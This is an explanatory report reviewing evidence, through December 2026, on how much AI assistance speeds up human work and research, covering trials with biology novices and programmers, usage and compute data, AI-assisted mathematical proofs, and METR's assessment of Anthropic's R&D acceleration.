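*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could give beginners practical skills, using laboratory tasks relevant to the fear that AI might help people misuse biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on the tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

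Only 4 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Experts surveyed for the project had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

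Analyzing all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. These results point to a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes no benefit.

Beginners gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, making their odds of a correct answer about four times as high (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). A person can copy a correct answer from one window to another, but has to learn to do practical work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model,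 probably because a video can show how a movement should look.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI slowed programmers down, even though writing software involves no physical work and a programmer can often test an AI's answer immediately. METR ran the trial with 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models at the time.

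Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of the time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

In other trials, AI had saved programmers up to 56 per cent of their time, but on small artificial tasks. Participants in one wrote a very simple web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial knew their code very well, and their projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines. An assistant helps less in these conditions. The trial is good evidence about experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but Becker and colleagues warn against applying its results to other kinds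 of programming or later models.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI saved the original developers 18 per cent of their time, with a range from a 38 per cent saving to a 9 per cent loss. For the new developers, it estimates a saving of 4 per cent, with a range from a 15 per cent saving to a 9 per cent loss.

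Both figures are probably too low, because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part in a trial that required them to do half their work without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

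This can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so using it on all ten would save a quarter of the total time. If the developer enters only the other five in the trial, it will find no saving. The times for tasks that developers did enter also became hard to interpret, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

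METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models do speed developers up. This is likely, given the direction of the bias and what developers told METR in interviews. But the trial gives little idea of how much, so METR is considering other ways to measure the speedup, such as running shorter trials with higher pay or giving everyone a fixed task so that participants can't choose which work to include.

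### Felt and measured gains

Technical workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than the savings in METR's trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates when asked about the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded.

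Speed and value differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might use AI to make an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. They worked ten times as fast, but if they would never have made the chart without AI, it may have added almost nothing to the value of their work. Value is the more useful measure for estimating how much AI accelerates research, although it is harder for respondents to judge.

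METR (2026) also estimated speedups from records of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Anthropic's coding agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR regards these as a soft upper limit and thinks the real gain in productivity is substantially lower. The table converts the trial results into speeds for comparison, where 1 means that AI makes no difference.

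| Evidence | Date | Speed with AI compared with working without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with 16 experienced developers | Early 2025 | 0.84 (range 0.72 to 0.98) |
| The same developers' own estimate | Early 2025 | 1.25 |
| Second trial, 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 (range 0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 (range 0.92 to 1.18) |
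| Records of seven METR staff | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Survey of 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | 3 (median) |

Some of the difference between the trials and the survey is probably real, because the survey came later and included many enthusiastic users of agents. But there are good reasons to think that people exaggerate. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR examined seven people who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

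In that trial, developers overestimated the time they saved by about 40 percentage points. Someone who claims to work three times as fast is claiming to save 67 per cent of their time. If they overestimated by as much as the developers did, they would really save 27 per cent and work about 1.4 times as fast. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge their savings by this much, but the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported could be overstated in the same way.

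Other professions show a similar pattern. In the earlier Kenyan study, every clinician surveyed thought the AI tool had improved their care, and three quarters called the effect substantial. The later trial found better decisions, so the clinicians may have been right about their own work, but it did not find healthier patients. By contrast, the laboratory novices who had AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People may be more sceptical of an assistant when a failed experiment shows them that its advice did not work.

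### When the assistant is taken away

Whether an AI assistant makes its user more skilled matters because the user can lose access to it, for example when its price rises, the service fails or an employer forbids it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of trials in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or answered questions about a text. Those given AI did better while they had it. When they lost access after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

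Liu and colleagues think people had come to expect immediate answers. The trials measured the effect shortly after the help ended, so they don't show whether it would fade within the hour or build up over years of daily use. If it builds up, people could lose some of the skills they need to judge an AI's advice just as they come to rely on it more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested a longer break from AI. They asked 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The trial ran from May to July 2026, so participants gave up much more recent models than people in most other trials did. Those who stopped for two weeks felt slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Some asked a friend or colleague for help they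 would normally have got from AI.

According to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, Zhao and colleagues found no change in how long people worked each day. This is weak evidence about productivity, because someone with fixed hours works just as long with a worse tool and gets less done. A fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group, and the effect on loneliness was smaller than the trial was designed to detect. Still, the trial is a reminder that assistants replace some help from other people, which has benefits beyond the answer.

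### Agents and whole organisations

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a particular tool caused people to do better at a particular task. But trials take time, and the tool is usually out of date by the time policymakers read the results. During the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and Hong and colleagues had to add both to the trial. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in a journal a year later.

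These trials also kept a person in charge, and in several of them that person seems to have limited the results. For example, doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI does much of the research without waiting for a person to read and approve each step. Both the small gains for assisted people and AI's high scores on written cases are therefore weak evidence about whether this will happen. Only tests in which agents do research by themselves can measure how well they work without a person choosing the problem and catching mistakes.

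Gains for individuals also don't always carry over fully to their employers. If a programmer saves five hours a week, but colleagues spend four more hours checking the extra code, the company gains only one hour. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from the software company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individuals were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data come from a vendor's records rather than a randomized experiment, so something other than AI may have caused part of these increases. To find out, researchers would have to assign whole teams to work with or without AI for months, but METR has already had trouble persuading individual developers to give up AI for half of their tasks.

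## What the public, firms and scientists do with AI

A trial measures how AI affects a few hundred people who agreed to take part. Usage records cover far more people and show which tasks they bring to AI when no researcher has assigned any. The records are weaker evidence of benefit because they don't show how the same people would have managed without AI. But whether people use cheap expertise from AI in daily life or in research depends partly on what they want done, and usage records are the best evidence of that.

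### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no person had to read them. Six of the seven authors had posts at OpenAI, which gave them access that outsiders lack. The sample covers free and paid personal accounts. It leaves out company and university accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages.

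In June 2024, people with personal accounts sent ChatGPT about 451 million messages a day, 47 per cent of them about work. A year later they sent 2.6 billion a day, 27 per cent of them about work. Work messages more than tripled, but other messages increased eightfold. New users with different habits explain little of the change, as people who had used ChatGPT for some time also used it more and more for private purposes.

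In nearly 80 per cent of conversations, users sought practical guidance (such as a training plan for a runner), information or help with writing. They asked for tutoring or teaching in about one message in ten. Writing was the most common use at work, and in about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. Only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming, and 1.9 per cent were about relationships and personal reflection.

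These habits resemble Zuckerberg's picture of an assistant for everyone. Rich families have always been able to hire a tutor, a fitness coach or an editor. ChatGPT now offers similar help to its users, most of whom probably had none of these before. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion in benefits in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. National income leaves out most benefits of this kind, so AI could make people noticeably better off without visibly raising economic growth.

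In 49 per cent of ChatGPT messages, users wanted information or advice to help them decide something. In 40 per cent they wanted it to produce something, such as an email, and in the rest they expressed a view or a feeling. Requests for advice were growing faster. Users still have to judge advice and act on it, and many people in the randomised trials lost most of the benefit at that stage. At work, users asked for a finished piece of work in 56 per cent of messages.

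The number of messages is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to research, because there are few researchers. A million scientists who each sent 20 messages a day would account for less than 1 per cent of the total in June 2025. The sample also misses the programs in which professional developers use AI. In the first study for the Anthropic Economic Index, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found that 33 per cent of work-related conversations with Claude concerned programming. The corresponding share for ChatGPT would have been only about 16 per cent even if every programming message had been for work. The two companies have different customers, so neither company's data represent AI use in general.

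OpenAI has since reported that the balance between work and other use on personal accounts followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. The fastest-growing tasks at work included content creation, health-related documents and looking up information, all of which help people with jobs they already do.

### A billion users, mostly on the free version

By December 2026 more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report on an OpenAI press briefing. Two years earlier there were 300 million. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's assistant each have about a billion monthly users. Monthly counts also include people who open an app only once or twice.

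More than 100 million ChatGPT users, roughly one in twelve, pay for it or have an employer who does. The rest use it for free, but cannot choose which model OpenAI gives them or how much computing power it spends on their questions. Access to some AI help has therefore spread much more widely than access to the strongest AI.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report in The Information that ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. It still took less than four years. A person with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, whereas factories had to be rebuilt to use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption fits organisations better than it fits individuals.

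### Where the computing power goes

A question about dinner uses far less compute than an agent that works on a program for a day, so the division of compute shows what AI companies' resources go into better than the number of messages does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Only OpenAI among them has disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more with the same electricity, so Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in those two years.

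In 2024 OpenAI spent most of its compute budget on research and development. Press reports that Epoch AI collected put its spending that year at $3 billion for training models, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for running models for customers. Research and training took about 70 per cent of the total, though this share is approximate because the reports spread the $1 billion over several years. Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Another Epoch analysis put the customers' share at about 40 per cent.

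Research received a smaller share of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 than in 2024, but the total was much larger. The table multiplies each year's share by Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 270,000 | 870,000 | 3.2 times |
| Running models for customers | 120,000 | 870,000 | 7.5 times |
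| Total | 390,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5 times |

OpenAI's researchers had about three times as much computing power as the year before, though customers' use grew more than twice as fast. The researchers' computing budget rose less, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion according to Epoch AI, which would fit a fall in the price of computing power. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Outsiders don't know how that will be split, but if research still gets half, its budget will be about five times what it was in 2024.

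The split between research compute and compute used to serve customers is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly a consumer business, because an ordinary consumer company does not use half of its production capacity to design its next product. The split is weaker evidence for the acceleration outcome, because research compute includes training models that will answer questions about recipes, and for most of this period people decided which experiments to run on it. The customer share also includes some research, such as when a chemist outside OpenAI uses its models to plan an experiment.

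A growing share of AI revenue comes from firms rather than consumers. PYMNTS reports that business clients brought in 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue by July 2026, and that the company expected their share to reach half by the end of the year. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by July because it was popular with large companies. Firms can spend much more on AI than households, and saving an hour of a programmer's time is worth more money than planning a holiday.

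If compute goes where it earns most, as Zuckerberg argues, more of it will go to business. Businesses mostly buy help with ordinary work, so the revenue trend is better evidence for Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI will take over a wide range of jobs than for a rush into research. AI companies are the exception, since they give researchers compute that earns nothing until a better model goes on sale.

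### A company that set out to double its output

Software companies have gone furthest in using AI. In surveys from 2026, more than 70 per cent of developers said they used it every day. Some employers insist on it, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues can check before someone merges it into the main version.

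The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This calculation covers the 564 of the company's 802 developers who had at least three active months. The company's own measure, which counts merged changes and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

Something other than AI may have caused part of this rise. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, and chance could explain either. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that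 grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI and kept rising as they used it more, but the company reached its target only in the tenth month. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of delay, though they expect it to last decades across the whole economy. Older code also limited the gain. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in earlier ones, though the newer projects' more modern technology may explain part of the difference.

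He and colleagues found little sign that engineers were splitting one change into two to reach a numerical target. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The number of changes that added features roughly doubled, and the number of bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. The records do not show whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones that AI had introduced, or what the added code was worth to customers.

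Checking the code became the bottleneck. The company's proposed changes rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company gave much of this work to AI as well. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89 per cent, and often approved them without comment. The share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

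Economic models of weak links often treat the human share of the work as fixed, but this company reduced it within a year. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. This measure would not detect code that works today but that nobody will understand in three years.

The company placed no limit on spending for AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while each developer made 1.7 times as many changes. In April it paid roughly $19 per change, which is still little compared with an engineer's salary. As AI work of a given quality gets cheaper, firms may not spend less on it, because they may buy far more.

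He and colleagues regard the company as unusually favourable to AI and its results as an upper bound for the industry. Other field studies found smaller effects. Heilman and colleagues, for example, studied 16,223 engineers at Microsoft and found about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. Engineers could be using more AI because they are busy that week, so that figure may be too high.

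### From code to products

More code is useful only if it becomes a product that someone wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains at each step from code to product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool: one that completes lines of code, an agent that works alongside the developer, and an agent that works alone.

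| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Part of the fall from 17.3 to 1.3 occurs because AI tends to write long programs, and lines of code were never a good measure of work. The drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases is more informative, because a pull request is a complete piece of work that a developer thought worth proposing. Each release may contain more changes than before, in which case 30 per cent more releases would understate the gain.

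Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly in Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps failed to find even a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

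People also have limited time to use apps. If every developer becomes twice as productive, they will compete harder for about the same total number of hours, as when both sides in a lawsuit hire better lawyers. Something similar has happened with books. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that AI had tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality declined.

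Demirer and colleagues estimate from the way the gains shrink that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25. Jones and Tonetti assumed 0.3 between tasks in the whole economy. The two numbers measure different things, but both imply that a person who has to finish a job by hand gains little from an unlimited supply of half-finished work. The estimate applies while people do the later steps, and at the company He and colleagues studied, AI had already begun to take over one of them.

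The marketplaces leave out software that firms write for their own use, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters especially for AI companies, because a program that makes an experiment run faster has value as soon as one research team starts using it, without an app store listing or consumers with free time to use it.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely connected with the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a simple family that mathematicians already understood. If this is true, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had worked out with an internal version of Claude.

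He wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day, the communities behind Lean and its library of theorems, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct.

The volunteers had to rule out two kinds of error. First, a checking program might have a flaw and accept a step that does not follow. To guard against this, they ran several checkers written by different people. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Second, the proof might be sound but establish an easier statement than Riemann's. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement was identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib.

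According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently confirmed that all 175,187 files pass and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checks this thorough leave very little doubt that the theorem is true. The proof also covers a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but leaves the most general versions of the conjecture open.

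Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. As of early December, it had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute wrote the rules before AI could do such work, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

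Lean can show that a proof is right, but the only evidence of who had the ideas is Alpöge's own account. He says he worked with Claude for months and steered it towards a promising approach, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. For one step, he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and no outsider watched the work. But as a mathematician, he had little to gain from giving Claude so much of the credit.

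Other mathematicians had mixed feelings. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was excited but pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing something he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). On the same day, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo published an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years' work without AI, and Conrad considered the draft credible. If Masullo can finish it, AI would have brought the discovery forward only a little, even though it cut the labour from years to months.

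### Proofs faster than people can read them

Earlier, in July 2026, Alpöge said he had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, with Claude's help, and in September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and also carries a Clay prize. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This turned money into research on a scale no individual mathematician could afford. Many people find the result credible.

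Who deserves the credit is less clear. OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. Two of those rivals were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and Buckmaster says OpenAI followed the same route that he and Alpöge had been exploring with Claude and OpenAI's own Codex. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished ideas that mathematicians had typed into its tools, which the company strongly denies. If the main idea came from people, the agents did an enormous amount of technical work very quickly, but on a plan they did not devise.

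On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean. OpenAI said the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported. In one manuscript, the model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that confines the zeros of the zeta function to a narrower strip than mathematicians could previously establish. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even this in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. A proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

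Hundreds of old problems have been solved since September, the newspaper adds, and mathematicians have thousands of pages of AI-generated argument to work through. A list of solved problems can make AI look more capable than it is, because companies seldom publish the problems their models failed to solve. Many of the solved problems may also have stayed open because few people had worked on them.

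Neither objection applies to the Clay problems, which some of the world's best mathematicians had tried to solve. In the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven problems, it recognised a solution to only one. AI then contributed to a verified proof of another and a credible claim to have solved a third within three months. This is good evidence that mathematics as a field now produces proofs faster, at least where a company is willing to pay for the attempt.

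The gains are very unequal. Anthropic's proof came from an internal version of Claude and OpenAI's manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so most mathematicians could not have used the same systems. For now, the acceleration depends on which problems these two companies choose to use compute on, and both have commercial reasons to prefer famous ones. Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

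People's understanding has not kept up. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof, but others will need a long time to absorb them. Mathematicians reading proofs are in much the same position as the engineers reviewing twice as many changes, except that Lean's checks are far more reliable than an automated code review. Anyone, including another AI, can build on a theorem that Lean has checked without first understanding why it is true. If AI systems start choosing good questions too, the need for people to understand each result would no longer limit the pace of progress. Until then, mathematicians have to find out which of the new methods are worth reusing.

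Faster mathematics will not necessarily speed up technology. Many published theorems were proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and some of them no longer need that assumption. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and engineers could already rely on it. Aircraft designers have likewise calculated airflow for decades without a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The methods in the new proofs may have uses of their own, though probably not for some years.

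### The disputed enzyme

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to speed up early and fields with slow experiments to lag behind. Biology is a test of the second prediction. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic had announced the discovery in September 2026. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and a new one can become a tool for medicine or industry. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), how much of the credit belonged to Claude. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

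The two accounts imply very different speed-ups. If Claude found the system with little help, it did in a short time what took a laboratory years. If it started from the group's findings, it may only have shortened the end of a long project. If the last six months of a four-year project shrink to two weeks, for example, the whole project takes about 42 months instead of 48, which is only 1.13 times as fast. A program like Lean cannot settle which account is right, because a claim about an enzyme has to be tested in the laboratory, and even those tests would not show where the idea came from.

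Disputes like these could slow research. AI is most useful to scientists who show it their unfinished work, as Sijbrandij did with his medical data. A laboratory that suspects an AI company of competing with it has good reason to keep its best ideas to itself, or to pay for a model that runs on its own machines.

The enzyme is a single result, even on Anthropic's account. If AI were accelerating medical biology as a whole, more drug candidates would pass their trials and more new medicines would reach patients each year. A candidate that AI helped to design in 2026 might spend six years in trials, so approvals could stay flat into the 2030s even if laboratories had become much faster. The success rate in early trials would change sooner because those trials are shorter. A company would also find it harder to inflate that rate with one well-chosen discovery.

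## Measurements of AI research inside the companies

Researchers can test a new AI model within days of training it, so a speed-up in AI research should become visible years before one in medicine. For most of 2026, outsiders had little evidence except AI companies' own statements. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data, and OpenAI released new figures on how its researchers use AI.

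### METR's access to Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR accepted no payment, but it did accept free tokens, most of which it used to analyse data.

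METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses material that AI companies normally keep secret, including test scores for unreleased models, the compute used for training, the efficiency of training methods over the years, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. This let METR ask about figures it did not understand, but it depended on Anthropic's staff to explain them.

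The unreleased models matter because a company can use a new model for its own research well before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

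### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concludes that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress on these tests in one year.

The confidence interval covers only the chance variation within METR's main analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration. A company trains only a few leading models a year, so one unusually strong or weak model can change the estimated trend. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, a document describing the model's abilities and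 risks. METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations METR gives for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was. If the models really gained 13.5 points a year before October 2025 instead of 10, a gain of 19 points a year would be only 1.4 times as fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be misleading. For the industry as a whole, the 1.4 deserves more weight because it is less likely to reflect one company catching up with the others.

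METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Most of those on the project came to think that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Doubling the pace is a large speedup, but it falls short of the acceleration outcome.

The index has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than in the years before. The speed-up began roughly when companies started training models to reason step by step before answering. AI can have contributed little to it, as METR's trial found that AI still slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. One good research idea can therefore nearly double the pace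 for a while, so a faster rise does not by itself show that AI caused the latest speed-up.

Most tests in the index have answers that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and does not know how far it applies to messier ones. Making a program run faster is an example of a well-specified task, and deciding which research project should get the company's compute next year is an example of a messier one.

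The estimate could also be too low. METR cites signs that some growth rates had increased again shortly before the assessment ended, and cases in which the index had risen more slowly than AI's real-world effect. An average over the year since October 2025 would hide a speed-up that came mostly in the last few months.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the company would otherwise have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. At METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would otherwise have progressed about 1.1 times as fast. These calculations leave out whatever help AI already gave before October 2025, so they understate its total contribution to research.

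The percentage is based on judgement rather than a formula. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic kept adding compute, but this would explain an acceleration only if it had added compute faster than before. In interviews and surveys, staff described large gains from AI. METR considers their answers consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they would also fit a smaller effect. Other changes could have contributed, such as more staff, more compute for experiments or an unusually good training method. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

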